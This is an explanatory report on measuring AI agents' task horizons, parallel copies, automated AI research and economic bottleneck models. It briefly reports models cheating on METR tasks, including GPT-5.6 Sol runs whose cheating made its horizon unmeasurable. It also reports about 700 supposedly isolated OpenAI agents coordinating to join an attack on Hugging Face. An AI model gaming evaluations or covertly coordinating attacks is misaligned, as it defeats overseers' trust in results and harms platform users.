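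All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct totals, accuracy was still somewhat lower at the 100th turn than at the first, though this drop nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When the team inserted wrong totals, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no more resistant. This is probably because models trained to continue text tend to continue error-filled text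 with more errors. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so a change in post-training fixed a problem that greater size had not.

The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could add no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, Gemini's accuracy would be 99.81% per number and GPT-5's 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would allow a task 18 times as long.

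Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than real work, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. The team found that earlier errors also led to later ones in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping. But the step counts can't be converted into hours of office work.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures the length of real tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which works as follows:

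1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions clear enough for a program to grade the result.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and for tasks without reliable times it uses estimates.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
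4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, can be a long task.

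The people in these comparisons are new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so a two-hour task in METR's suite may take an experienced employee less than two hours.

### From a half-life to a falling hazard

In 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was shorter but had doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days compared with 212. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

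$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the same rule, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon for any given success rate doubles in the same time.

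This is the fatal-error formula with minutes in place of steps, and its fit to the agents' results suggested that agents of that period rarely recovered from mistakes. The formula fitted people's results less well. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on under 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes. METR's data may also have mixed stronger and weaker people, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person had a constant hazard.

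Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve adds a parameter *k* that lets the hazard change during the task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. *k* for agents had changed little over the years, so newer models had mainly reduced the hazard throughout the task without changing the shape of its decline. A falling hazard may mean that agents recover from some errors. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as in the example with two error rates. Success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

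The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The table applies three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The third is METR's, with β set to 1, which reproduces the ratio measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
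| METR's curve, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 20% |

The last two curves give similar predictions for long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the fits to METR's actual data, which do not clearly favor either curve. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### The latest horizons and the ceiling on measurement

Progress has sped up since METR's first estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the larger task set METR introduced in January 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. The 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which appeared in February 2026.

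By then the best models were solving most of the tasks METR had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that 19 tasks in the suite took people more than 8 hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to set an upper bound on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails, and few remained. METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

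Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it dropped them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks let researchers measure longer horizons but are expensive to calibrate. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would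 require 3,200 hours of skilled labor, so the human times for the longest tasks are often estimates.

### How far the trend depends on the method

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every estimate is too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data including the uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. An untested possibility is that METR gave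 its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short relative to those for short ones and could change the growth rate.

Time-horizon estimates depend more on the statistical model as fewer tasks in the suite remain hard for AI models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its analysis had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

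A group at the Quebec AI institute Mila and its partners approached the question from the models' results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Each model gets an ability θ, and each task gets a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

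$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The team fitted this to a table of successes and failures on several benchmarks, without using any human times. About half of the table was filled in. The team then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's original 170 tasks with the time people had needed for them. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

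The team used the line to estimate how long tasks from other benchmarks take humans. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the fastest recorded human time. This test excluded challenges that no model had solved, because the method cannot place them on the scale. The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours for the strongest models in the study. These results mostly agree with METR's figures for 2025.

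BRIDGE is only partly independent of METR, because it converts difficulty into hours using METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. If those measurements misstated how much longer the long tasks take than the short ones, BRIDGE would have the same error. It still shows that METR's trend isn't limited to METR's tasks or to its way of fitting a curve for each model.

The difficulty of a task for AI may not rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead. It found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from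 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extrapolated from growth between 2 and 30 minutes would expect too much growth beyond that range.

### Untidy work and the 50% standard

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, little contact with other people, and results that a program can grade. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. Code that passes its tests may still be too poorly organized for a company to use. Horizons in other fields have grown similarly but from different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

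The November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, citing a report in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain these weaker results. Two tasks are too few to show how fast judgment is improving, but they show that a model can finish a week of programming and still fail at choosing what is worth doing.

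A 50% success rate is enough to save time on work that is quick to check, as the example of the 8-hour job showed. The other common objection, that nobody would hire a person who fails half the time, does apply to an agent that pays invoices unsupervised, for which 50% is far too low. The high reliability that matters most for unsupervised work is also the least well measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

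The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks belong to the first group can delegate them with more confidence than the average suggests. Running the same agent again would not have helped on the tasks it always failed.

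Task length may stop being a useful measure for projects that take months. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on the last, while a month-long project usually benefits from division. If that holds for AI, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning pieces to others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can complete without seeing the whole could itself take two months.

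## What changes when one model runs as many copies

Running more copies of a trained model changes what a user can get done, even though the model gains no new abilities. The simplest reason is that the user can try the same problem many times.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

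$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

One fatal error is enough to fail a long task, but when many copies of a model attempt the same problem, only one has to succeed. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries looks useless on a test, yet at least one of a hundred copies will probably solve it.

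Bradley Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), using models that are now obsolete. One open-weight model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs in a single attempt. With 250 attempts per bug, it fixed 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time.

Someone still has to find the good answer among the 250. For software, a program can run tests on each answer, but tests sometimes pass bad code. If a checker accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, the share of accepted answers that are right is

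$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose many copies of a model attempt a problem. Each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers will then be right. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change that share. If the chance of being right falls to 0.1%, only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right, so harder problems need stricter checkers.

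When no checker exists, a user can take the most common answer. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Brown's team found that further attempts stopped helping after several hundred, whether they chose the answer by voting or with a second model trained to score answers.

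Averages across problems can also mislead. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 10% chance of solving any problem in one half of a set and a 0.01% chance of solving any problem in the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, and a forecaster who applied the formula to that average would expect a hundred attempts at each problem to solve 99% of the set. They would actually solve about half, because they would solve only about 1% of the harder problems.

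A few failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. METR gives each agent only six attempts at a task, and a model that succeeds once in 20 tries will fail all six 74% of the time. With a hundred attempts and a reliable checker, the same model would succeed 99% of the time.

### Dividing a job among agents

Copies can also work on different parts of one job. If *n* agents can share a fraction *q* of the work and one agent has to do the rest alone, the job goes faster by a factor of

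$$\frac{1}{(1-q) + q/n}$$

When *q*, the share of the work that can be split among agents, is 95%, 20 agents finish about 10 times as fast as one. A thousand agents finish just under 20 times as fast, and adding more can't raise the speedup above 20. These figures come from Amdahl's law, which leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. Eight agents who all talk to one another form 28 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

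*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, including web browsing, software engineering and financial analysis. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave a team the same tools, instructions and total compute as a single agent. In some teams the agents worked separately and the system merged their results. In others they talked to one another as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

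Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's debts while another studies its sales. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On web browsing, teams of equals scored 9.2% higher than a single agent.

A single agent can see the full history of its work, but team members have to summarize their work for one another, and each summary loses information and uses up part of the budget. By the study's measure, teams of separate agents also amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results before combining them.

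Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks that a single agent got right more than 45% of the time. As models improve, teams of agents should therefore lose their advantage on today's tasks, though people may then give them harder ones. The researchers' formula for predicting scores explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. It is better at choosing between designs, and identified the best team structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

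Because the study fixed the total compute, it shows when to split a budget among agents, but not what happens when a company buys more chips and runs more copies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its title refers to a book in which Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The tokens used per agent fell as the number of agents building an application grew to about eight, then rose as more were added. These figures measure token use, not the quality of the application, and the best number of agents surely depends on the job. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the trade-off to the growth of firms, which gain from size up to a point and then lose from it.

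### Checking a 15,000-page proof

Recent examples from mathematics are much larger. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced 43.1 million lines of code.

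The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains why writing these proofs is slow for people. Lean requires every step, including the obvious ones that proofs for human readers skip, and very little of mathematics has been written in Lean for new proofs to build on.

Writing a proof in Lean suits many copies of a model because the work can be divided. Once a lemma has an exact statement, one agent can use it while another is still proving it. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Axiom's system broke one proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Lean also rejects any invalid step, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed through the others' work the way mistakes did in the teams that Kim and colleagues studied. A person still has to check that the definitions and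 the final statement mean what mathematicians intend.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the finished proof contains 2.05 million declarations (definitions and proved statements), or about one per second for 24 days. If Axiom had run 50 agents, a single agent working at the same speed as each of them would have needed more than three years to do the same work. Nobody ran that comparison. A single agent might have lost track of such a large project, or it might have avoided some duplicated work.

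People did much more than start the agents. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, and the agents began from a blueprint of the proof. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published arguments. The most serious concerned a 1986 proof of an essential theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to a claim in that proof. The system proved a new theorem to fill the gap, in collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the field's leading experts.

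A month earlier, Claude agents had completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Members of DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, helped build the project's platform, which kept a single tree of 29,500 intermediate theorems that people and agents could work on in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). On November 4, Axiom followed with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines of code.

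A team at Tsinghua University measured how much parallel work helped on part of the same classification. Its system proved four of the key theorems between January and August 2026. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that running independent tasks side by side made the system 4.2 times as fast. The proofs form a network of 30,298 statements, and the longest chain, in which each statement depends on the one before, has 458 links. If every statement took equally long, unlimited agents could work at most 66 times as fast as one. The actual gain was much smaller, partly because the system made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project.

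In early September, a member of the Tsinghua team said that a complete check of the classification was still very far off. Axiom announced a complete check less than eight weeks later. The two groups used different systems, so the number of agents can't explain the whole difference. But a forecast based on the Tsinghua project's pace would have been wrong by years.

### Effects that no single copy has

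Copies of a model share its mistakes. Suppose a million people ask for advice on the same tax rule, and each has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 people get bad advice on each new rule. If all the copies give the same answer, nobody gets bad advice on most rules, but all million people get it on about one rule in a hundred. A tax office that can correct 10,000 returns may be unable to correct a million. A test that reports only the average error rate can't distinguish the two cases, because the average is 1% in both.

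Shared mistakes also weaken second opinions. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time, but if they always agree, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Copies of one model fall in between, because their answers vary at random but come from the same training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, in code that engineers wrote. The reviewer might catch a smaller share of the bugs in code that Claude wrote, if it overlooks the same things as the author.

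Heavy use also makes rare behavior happen often. If a model does something harmful in one task out of a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. When the model handles ten million tasks a day, the harmful behavior happens about ten times a day.

Institutions built around human effort come under strain when copies produce work faster than people can check it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used to receive about 800 submissions. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining the work. Writing a paper used to take enough effort to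 discourage careless submissions, and the new rules replace some of that effort.

Overload can set in suddenly even if the amount of work rises steadily. A security team might need a day on average to repair a software flaw, with flaws arriving at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a flaw's arrival to its repair is 2 days if the team is busy half the time, 10 days if it is busy 90% of the time, and 100 days at 99%. Once flaws arrive faster than one a day, the backlog grows without limit. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that patching them had become the bottleneck.

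Copies can also act together when nobody intends them to. METR's August 2026 investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Testing one agent by itself could not have revealed this coordination.

### Copies that speed up AI research

AI companies also use copies of a model to build the next one. If the next model is better at research, its copies may build its successor sooner, and the scale of training and the scale of use then reinforce each other.

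In one experiment at Anthropic, parallel agents researched how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents, which shared their findings, closed 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in compute. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

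#### When progress speeds up

Faster research may not keep accelerating, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose each equal step in capability takes *r* times as much research effort as the one before, and each step also multiplies the total labor available, human and AI, by *u*. If labor is all that matters, the time per step is multiplied by *r*/*u*, so progress speeds up only if *u* is greater than *r*.

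Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A common way to model this, the Cobb–Douglas function, multiplies powers of the two inputs:

$$\text{research effort} = \text{labor}^{a} \times \text{compute}^{1-a}$$

With compute fixed, progress speeds up only if *u*ᵃ is greater than *r*. The table shows how many months the first three steps take if the first takes 12 and *r* is 2.

| Labor multiplied per step by | Only labor matters (*a* = 1) | Labor and compute matter equally (*a* = ½) |
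|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12, 8, 5.3 | 12, 13.9, 16.0 |
| 6 | 12, 4, 1.3 | 12, 9.8, 8.0 |

If labor triples at each step, progress accelerates if only labor matters and slows down if compute matters equally. Increasing the compute for experiments would help in the second case, but running more copies also takes chips, which a company may have to divert from experiments.

Even this formula may overstate what extra copies add, because it assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If every idea needs a test that uses a fixed amount of compute, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips can run no more tests than before. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable advances showed little benefit in small models, which supports this objection because researchers could recognize such advances only in large experiments. However, Lourie and colleagues compared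 two transformer designs correctly using only tiny models. Copies with plenty of time can also plan experiments better, catch bugs before a run and make the code faster. Anthropic measures that last skill with a fixed test in which its models speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports on a workshop where some experts expected automated research to lead to rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

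#### Measurements at Anthropic

Estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on the measure used. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much as they would without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

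The most direct evidence on the pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

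METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

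1. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed everything, twice as fast would do. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If they matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, labor has to rise by the square of that range, or four to nine times.
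3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. But self-reports are weak evidence, and the tenfold figure depends on the assumed balance between labor and compute. By the same reasoning, the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers would imply an initial boost of only two to three times.

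Scores may instead be rising faster because of the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gave this explanation for an acceleration on three of four measures. A new method can raise the rate of progress just once, while feedback should keep raising it, but a single acceleration is consistent with both. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

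The two explanations would be even harder to separate using evidence from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, without a lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much less plausible.

METR found no obstacle that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon. In a companion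 report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

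## When a capable tool changes an industry or an economy

Anthropic's engineers produce code much faster than they did in 2024, but the pace of improvement in the company's models has risen much less, probably because writing code is only part of building a model. In any trade, a tool can become far better at one task while the output of the whole job barely changes. A small improvement or a lower price also sometimes has a large effect, because it removes the last obstacle to wide use.

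### The part of the job that stays slow

Suppose a tool makes a fraction *f* of a job instant, and the worker uses the freed time to do more of the same job. The rest takes as long as before, so output rises by the factor that Amdahl's law gives for an unlimited number of agents:

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Someone usually has to check what the tool produces. The last column of the table assumes that checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take.

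| Share of the job the tool does | Output with no checking | Output with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

If no time is spent checking the tool's work, raising its share of a job from 95% to 99% multiplies output by five, as much as raising it from zero to 80%. Early measurements are therefore a poor basis for forecasting later gains. If a tool takes over another tenth of the original job every year, output grows by 43% in the first three years. Extending that growth rate gives a forecast of 2.9 times the original output after nine years, but output would be ten times the original.

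If checking the tool's work takes a tenth as long as doing that work by hand, output can rise at most tenfold, however much of the job the tool does. When the tool does 95% of the job, halving the checking time would raise output more than extending the tool to 99%.

The formula gives output per worker, but customers may not want that much more output. If output per worker rises fivefold and sales only double, the employer needs 60% fewer workers.

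### When one bad step spoils the rest

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break up in 1986. In the model, the failure of any step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on a consequence of the model, which is that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. For example, if a product needs five steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, 59% of products work. Perfecting one step adds 6.6 percentage points, but if machines have already perfected the other four, perfecting the last one adds ten, raising the share that work from 90% to 100%.

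*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, and a machine that takes over one task leaves more time for the rest. Suppose a report needs research and writing, and the quality of each equals the share of the day it gets. With an even split, each has a quality of 50%, and the report is worth 25% of a perfect one. An AI system that does the research at 40% quality is worse than the worker, but it frees the whole day for writing, so the report is worth 40%.

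Economists often use an exposure index, which adds up the tasks in a job that AI could do, to estimate how many jobs AI threatens. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, because automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable and can even raise workers' income. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even though the machines improve smoothly.

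*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of the tasks. Suppose a job has five consecutive steps that each take a person 10 minutes, and checking the AI's work takes a person 12 minutes, whether it did one step or all five. If the check finds a mistake, the person redoes everything the AI did. Handing over a single step never saves time, because the check takes longer than the step. Handing over all five breaks even when the AI succeeds at about 75% of steps, so the AI's progress up to that point saves the employer no time. At 90%, handing over all five saves 17.5 of the 50 minutes, and at 99% it saves 35.5.

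The effect on wages depends on which tasks are left. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that if technology removes the most demanding part of an occupation, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall. If it removes the easy parts, the remaining work takes more expertise, and wages can rise while employment falls.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same reasoning to national income. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

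Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones hold back the total. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of national income, while the supply of everything else stays the same. National income then rises by a factor of

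$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and at that value of σ an unlimited supply of it would raise national income by less than 1%. As a rough stand-in for everything people do at a computer, they also consider half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of national income. An unlimited supply of that work would raise national income by less than a fifth. This result depends heavily on σ, and at 0.75 national income would more than triple.

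The calculation also treats the people who used to do the automated work as idle, because it holds the supply of everything else fixed. If they and their equipment moved into the remaining work and were equally productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gains would be much larger.

| Share of income automated | Income if freed people stay idle | Income if they move to the remaining work |
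|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.79 times |
| 80% | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

When σ = 0, tasks must come in fixed proportions, and the second version reduces to the bottleneck formula for a single job. A programmer can't quickly become a nurse, so the middle column is probably closer to the truth in the short run.

Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations let workers move. In the slower one, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, growth looks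 the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave a few to people, so decades of growth figures would do little to show which outcome was coming.

The weakest part of this work is its history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Based on those answers, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the rate estimated from those answers, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

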